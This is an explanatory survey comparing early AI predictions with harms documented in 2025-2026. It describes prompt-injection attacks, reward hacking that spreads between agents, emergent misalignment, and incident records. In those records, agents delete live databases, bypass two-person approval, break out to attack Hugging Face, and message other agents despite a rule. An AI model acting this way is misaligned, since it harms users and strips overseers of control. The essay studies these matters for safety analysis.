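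### Did the films help to prevent it?

If *Colossus* and *The Terminator* frightened governments into keeping people in charge of weapons, the films would deserve credit for the absence of a Skynet, even though their predictions would seem to have failed.

The best evidence of influence concerns *WarGames*. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than that. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. So the film seems to have changed policy on hacking, but not on who may launch missiles.

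There is little evidence that films persuaded governments to keep people in control of nuclear launch. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the problem of weapons that decide whom to kill arriving before people have agreed on the rules. But his use of the phrase doesn't show that the films changed any decision, and most of the formal promises date from 2022 or later, decades after the films. Hollywood is also unlikely to have persuaded Soviet planners to keep officers in Perimeter. Leaders already have a reason to keep control of their most powerful weapons, and the false alarms gave them another.

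### Verdicts

Handing nuclear launch to a computer is listed here as "not seen", with no verdict, because there is no real event to compare with *Colossus*. Any handover would be a human decision. The film shows a single ceremonial transfer, while the current drift is towards software that prepares options for people.

In 1979, a simulation was mistaken for a real attack. False alarms have happened repeatedly, but none has started a nuclear war. The 1979 incident partly matches the imagined threat, since officers saw a simulated attack on live screens, but no intruder was involved and the computer had no power to launch weapons. Nobody intended the alarm, and the software was not intelligent. Language models have been seen recommending the use of nuclear weapons only in tests.

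There is no known case, even in tests, of a machine using weapons to stop people from switching it off, so this threat is rated "not seen". Again, there are no actual events to compare with how people imagined it would happen.

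## Harms that the early writers hardly described

All nine pathways started from an old prediction, so they could only lead to harms that somebody had predicted. This section works backwards, from harms that researchers documented in 2025 and 2026 to the earliest text that explains how each one comes about. Most of the closest precursors come from people who had just seen something go wrong and wrote it down, and few come from forecasters. Older texts may exist that nobody has connected with these harms.

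### Prompt injection

If a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, an applicant could hide a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example to explain why the problem is so hard to fix. A database treats commands and stored text differently, but nothing inside a language model enforces a boundary between the recruiter's request and the CV. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this allows theft when an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out.

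*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the nearest precursor, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

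Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. The remedy was a "capability", which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only files that the user already had permission to change.

Hardy described something close to one half of prompt injection, in which an outsider without privileges uses those of a program. David C adopts his term and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In the other half, the program treats data as instructions, which the Tymshare compiler never did with a file name. The precedent for this is SQL injection, which security researchers described in the 1990s, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately. A language model receives instructions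 and data through the same input, so David C thinks nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing e-mail got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 140 tries for an even chance of success against Claude and about 8 against Gemini. Contestants saw the whole conversation in advance, so real attackers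 would usually do worse.

Outside contests, researchers can easily find attempted prompt injections but struggle to find victims. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections, often to confuse or detect AI programs that collect their pages. When the researchers had models summarize pages containing injections, the models obeyed at most 8% of the time. Google ran a similar search and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most looked like pranks or experiments.

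### Confident false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) how ordinary training produces falsehoods. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by guessing, so guessing never lowers its expected score.

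They proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the test demands. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 50% sure loses one point on average by guessing. OpenAI's own models show why this matters. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first.

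The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the best large check of AI assistants' everyday answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Newer models may do better, and questions about recent news are harder than most.

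In the film 2001: A Space Odyssey, HAL 9000 confidently reports a fault that does not exist, but the film never explains the mistake. Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project, came closer to describing the problem in the 1980s, when he saw that a program could confidently answer questions outside its knowledge. He warned that a medical program asked about a rusty car might diagnose measles, because it contained facts about spots but not the fact that cars can't catch diseases. That program could only pick a wrong diagnosis from its list, whereas a language model can invent a court case, along with a judge and a quotation. Lenat's remedy was to type in more facts, but language models have absorbed vastly more facts than Cyc and still invent some.

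### Flattery and emotional dependence

Training on human approval encourages flattery, because people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery is and how it affects users. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers forum members had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

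Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Imagined quarrels produced larger effects. Neither a cold, machine-like style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect. People trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that fixes the problem may lose customers. The experiments measured people's intentions, not what they later did. The experiments with imagined quarrels compared the flattering reply with one that took the other side, so some of the difference may come from criticism changing people's minds.

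Two psychologists at Stanford had studied almost the same thing before chatbots were any good. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. Those it flattered felt better and thought more highly of the computer, although they knew the praise had nothing to do with their work. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, published the same year, Fogg and Nass reported that people worked longer for a computer that had helped them earlier. These experiments came very close to describing the effect on users, but the experimenters had written the flattery themselves. A machine that learns to flatter because flattery earns it reward is closer to Hibbard's smile-seeking AI and Yudkowsky's objection to it.

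Dependence has an older precursor. Weizenbaum noticed that people confided in ELIZA, and in 1976 he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as Smithsonian Magazine quotes him. He was describing behaviour he had seen, and he was right that the attachment comes from the person and requires very little of the machine. But he had not seen a program that remembers a user for months, or a company that earns money from each extra hour of conversation.

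It is less clear how much harm this attachment does. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because it went with less human contact. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey about a year later, and the link may exist because unhappy people seek out chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* reports on a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it.

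By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt. The product's design may therefore matter as much as the user's loneliness.

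### Fake sexual images of real people

Image generators trained on huge collections of captioned pictures can alter a photograph to match a description. A person needs no skill to upload a classmate's photograph and ask for a nude version, and the classmate may never have used the software.

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a report published in 2025. One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in seventeen said they had been targeted themselves. People may be reluctant to report this even in a survey.

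The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear, and it did not check which images showed real people or whether those people had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

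The nearest precursor is the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, in which the US Congress banned sexual pictures made by altering an image of an identifiable child. One of its stated reasons was that a picture with a child's face on another body could haunt the child for years. That description of the injury also fits the fake sexual images made with Grok. But Congress had in mind people editing pictures by hand with software, and the act protected only children. A federal law against publishing fake intimate images of adults followed in 2025.

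### Misconduct that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, where an agent is one working session of a model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a problem they could not solve. In the team experiments, agents could also read a file with their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Most agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the table shows its results from several of the experiments.

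| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
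| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Most of the experiments planted the first cheat, but agents also cheated without one. In teams that started with an empty file, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that worked in teams and did not read it.

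In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the habit was not very durable. Agents that had seen a cheat being accepted and stayed in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% among agents that started with an empty file. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

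The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so Vaid's 94% is a result for one model on one kind of task. It is also unclear whether agents infer from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed or just learn how to do it. The labels changed the cheating rate even when the code was identical, which supports the first explanation, but many agents copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

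Vaid compares the agents with the people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, who gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room did. The behaviour matches closely, but Asch was writing about people. The early writers on software imagined things spreading between machines, but in Brunner's novel and the real worms, a program copies itself. Vaid's agents read about a trick and wrote their own versions of it, much as the OpenAI agents with the message board passed on ideas.

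### Misconduct that spreads through training

Bad behaviour can also spread within a single model, from the task it is trained on to unrelated tasks. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) expands on a result first published in 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also suggested that a bored user try the pills in the medicine cabinet and that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the same training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time.

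Betley and colleagues then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Training on the same code no longer had the broad effect. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned not just how to write bad code but also something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give it to people. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, and Betley and colleagues found it stronger when a question looked like the training data.

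Training data can do harm even when it doesn't look bad. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and misalignment could pass between models in the same way. According to Nature Asia, the transfer works between models built on the same base, such as two copies of GPT-4.1, and most of the traits tested were simple.

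No early writer came close to suggesting that a machine taught one bad habit might take on a bad character. In 1950 Turing proposed educating a "child machine" with rewards and punishments, and warned that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. In the story Yudkowsky told in 2008, the army's tank detector learned the wrong lesson from its photographs, but the mistake affected only how it detected tanks.

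### What the early picture of AI lacked

Today's models have four features that most early writers left out or did not combine. They learn from human text, they take in data and instructions through one channel, their developers train them to please, and they run in many copies. If these omissions made the harms hard to foresee, each feature should help cause some of those harms. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each does, based on the evidence above.

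| Harm | Human text | One channel | Trained to please | Many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| False statements | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Flattery | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Emotional dependence | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Fake sexual images | No, but human pictures | No | No | No |
| Cheating between agents | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
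| Misconduct through training | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Learning from human text explains more of these harms than any other cause. It lets a model write a convincing false citation, and probably also lets it link insecure code to the kind of assistant that would provide it. A softbot could do neither, because its designers had entered all of its information by hand.

The single channel explains less, but one of Vaid's experiments tests it almost directly. Agents using GPT-4.1 received a note saying that the file of their teammates' work was for information only. Cheating fell only from 86% to 80%, so labelling the text as data did not stop the agents from treating it as guidance.

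Training models to win human approval explains their flattery, but it doesn't explain why users became attached to ELIZA, which had no training. Such training also doesn't always make cheating spread to other behaviour, since Claude Opus 5.5 too learned partly from human approval. Betley and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour even in a model that had never been trained as an assistant.

The number of copies is the weakest explanation. Early writers thought a great deal about copies, and Omohundro expected a machine to copy itself for its own protection. Identical copies matter for the owl experiment, but the cheating Vaid described also spread to other companies' models, so a shared file is enough for it to spread.

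None of the four explains why fake sexual images were hard to foresee. The image generator works as intended and does what its user asks. Futurists mostly worried about machines that would disobey, and security researchers mostly worried about criminals who wanted money or secrets. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate fits neither description. Congress could describe the harm in 1996 because people were already making such images by hand.

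## What today's threat models cover and what they leave out

The largest AI developers now publish their own threat models, in documents usually called safety frameworks. A framework names a few kinds of severe harm, describes how capable a model must be to cause each one, and commits the company to extra safeguards when a model reaches that level. Prompt injection, false statements, flattery and fake sexual images have no category of their own in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

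### The harms that companies and governments name

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains its method most clearly. Google looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also sets a capability level for models whose "instrumental reasoning" might let them evade basic oversight and undermine human control, a concern close to Omohundro's argument. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) had already highlighted resistance to shutdown in its coverage of the previous version.

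Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for attackers with basic scientific training and one for well-funded teams seeking a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. The third concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. There is no threshold for cyberattacks, although some of the worst misuse Anthropic has disclosed was hacking. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

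OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail the last test because it builds up slowly. OpenAI put self-copying and evading safeguards in a separate group for further study, and dropped persuasion, which the 2023 version had included. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

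OpenAI returned to manipulation in response to new rules in California and the EU. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit those rules. The framework has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of scientists wrote for governments, covers a wider range of risks, including crime, unreliable systems and lost jobs.

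In the table, "yes" means that a risk has a category of its own.

| Risk | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI (2025) | EU code | International report | Older pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joy's small groups with dangerous knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Programs that spread, extort and break in |
| Manipulation | No | Provisional | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, bots that pass for people |
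| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Good's machines that design better machines |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes | Omohundro's drives and Vinge's prisoner |
| Damage by unreliable systems | No | No | No | No | Yes | Weld and Etzioni's softbot |
| Fraud and fake images | No | No | No | No | Yes | Chatterbots for fraud, none for images |
| Jobs and personal autonomy | No | No | No | No | Yes | None of the nine |

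Every risk named in a company framework can be traced at least partly to a pathway described before deep learning. The frameworks notably leave out the softbot, a software agent that destroys data while following orders, even though such agents are among the best-documented cases of an old prediction coming true. They also leave out computers in command of weapons, perhaps because governments decide whether to allow that.

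The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who wrote them had read one another's work, as the futurists of the 1990s had. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a group in Beijing, argue that existing safety tests concentrate on known hazards. To widen the coverage, their *ForesightSafety Bench* includes 94 types of risk, among them flattery, reward hacking and "negative side effects", which is Weld and Etzioni's problem under a newer name. The 22 models they tested mostly did well on tests for harmful content and worse on tests for risky behaviour by agents. But the benchmark still covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It would have caught the softbot's mistake, but might well have missed a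 model that turns malicious after learning to write insecure code.

### 487 incidents, sorted by what happened

Unlike threat models, incident records start with events. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a source they could open and a quotation that established the event.

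The registry's most useful distinction is between realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, and demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. The paper about it called this a "real-world exploit", but nobody had documented any harm to a customer, so the registry lists it as demonstrated capability.

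| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack on real systems | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Flaws and demonstrations make up 59% of the 487 records but less than 3% of the realized harm. Among the cases where somebody was harmed, failures without an attacker are almost as common as attacks. Counting every record as an "incident" would instead suggest that most incidents involving agents are attacks.

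By the registry's count, 44 of the 92 failures involved physical machines that did not use generative AI, and only 38 involved a generative AI agent that itself took the harmful action. Of those 38, 34 did real harm.

Kumar and colleagues then compared their records with InjecAgent, a widely used test suite for agents. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, and in every case an attacker has hidden an instruction in a tool's output. The cases correspond to three of the twelve kinds of system in the registry: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. No case gives the agent a harmless task and a chance to do damage, so an agent could pass all 1,054 and still wipe a database during routine work.

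The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many times people ran agents without trouble, and successful safeguards seldom make the news. Harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous generative agents and in 8% of those on assistants. This gap may reflect reporting rather than autonomy, since researchers mostly report flaws in assistants, while the records on autonomous agents contain more real accidents and attacks. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. Kumar and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that sells security products for agents.

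### Rebuilding the accidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found a much more lopsided pattern. In their collection, 62 of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm had no attacker, and only 2 were prompt injections. Of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on products, 88 involved an attacker. In Kumar and colleagues' records, by contrast, 34 of the 81 realized harms by generative agents were failures without an attacker. Much of the gap probably comes from the rules for inclusion, because Wang, Alam and colleagues left out cases in which an agent's operator was malicious and counted attack campaigns separately.

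They also tested whether the reported causes were right. For each incident they built an offline copy and a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. The effect of the hazard on a given model is then

P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

In the Replit copy, the agent has to fix a bug in software whose tests use the same database as the live site. Current models wiped the live records in about half their attempts, but never in the control, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all 108 copies, GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, a difference of 17.7 percentage points. The researchers deliberately put the hazard in the agent's way, so the rates with the hazard don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use.

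All five models did more harm in the copies without an attacker than in those built from prompt injections. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 26% without an attacker and 0% with injections. Developers have put a lot of work into making models resist injected instructions, but defences that detect them don't help when a configuration file points at the wrong database. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for every model, but someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning.

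### Wrong about speed

Threat models also depend on when people expect an ability to arrive, and forecasters have guessed both too early and too late. Joy expected assemblers too soon, while Yudkowsky and Bensinger did not expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science.

In principle, people who misjudge when a threat will arrive can still build the right defence, though they finish it late, whereas people who misjudge its mechanism build the wrong one. For example, they might train gatekeepers to resist persuasion when the agents escape through a package server.

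An error about speed can leave the same gap. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and keeps a safety margin equal to six months of progress. If the pace of progress doubles, the margin lasts only three months, and the model is above the threshold without the safeguards for the next three. Google's framework accounts for this by allowing more frequent tests when progress speeds up.

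OpenAI had long tracked cyberattacks as a risk in its safety framework, but it made two errors before the break-in at Hugging Face. First, it underestimated what the model that escaped could do and so was not running monitoring on it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Second, it used the framework mainly to decide whether a model was safe to release. This model did its damage during a test, so a better forecast of its capabilities would not have fixed the second error.

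In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

### Do small failures matter to a framework about catastrophe?

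One defence of the frameworks is that they are right to ignore frequent small harms, because rare large ones can have a higher expected cost. In an invented example, agents destroy data 10,000 times a year at an average cost of $20,000, for a yearly loss of $200 million. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion is an expected yearly loss of $1 billion. An incident registry would contain thousands of entries for the data loss and none for the pandemic, so the mismatch between registries and frameworks is not in itself a fault. A company can also fix deletions with backups and ordinary product support.

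The argument depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If that probability is one in a million, the expected loss from the pandemic falls to $10 million and the deletions matter more. The argument also assumes that the small harms and the large ones have separate causes.

Critics dispute that assumption and see small failures as early forms of large ones. Their best evidence is the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May without grasping its importance. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated that first step with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Half the agents could not finish their task because their decryption key had gone to another agent. A configuration file listed a message board, and 11 of the 35 stranded agents posted requests for their key, the first after about a minute. When the file listed a read-only server instead, none of 70 agents posted. In further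 runs with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 stranded agents posted anyway, though those runs also included a sentence about scoring that may have encouraged them. No agent got its key, and the experiment stopped well short of a break-in.

More autonomy can also make a familiar failure more damaging. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 types and found every type at both low and high autonomy. How far the damage spread, and whether anyone could stop or undo it, varied with the level of autonomy. While fixing a bug, Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's access to get around a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, and most of the people affected had never used the agent.

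However, many small failures don't lead to larger ones. Of the 72 real-world incidents collected by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 23 came from acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or database. More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes, and there are signs that they do. For 23 of the 72 incidents, including a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency, only older or weaker models repeated the failure. Accidents like deleted databases also don't lead to a biological weapon, so the critics' argument is no reason to rank that risk lower.

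The early-warning argument therefore holds for one kind of small failure, in which an agent goes past a limit to get around an obstacle to its task. The agent at PocketOS and the agents that broke into Hugging Face all did this. Greater ability makes such an agent more dangerous, because it can get past more obstacles. Frameworks that leave these cases to customer support ignore evidence about loss of control, even though they classify loss of control as catastrophic.

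Companies have begun to accept this. Google now considers the history of related incidents when it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, makes investigating misaligned behaviour part of the case for continuing to train a model. Outsiders will find it harder to use this evidence. Of the 27 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues attribute to an agent overreaching its goal, 21 happened in companies' own test environments, and the public learns of such incidents only if the company publishes them.
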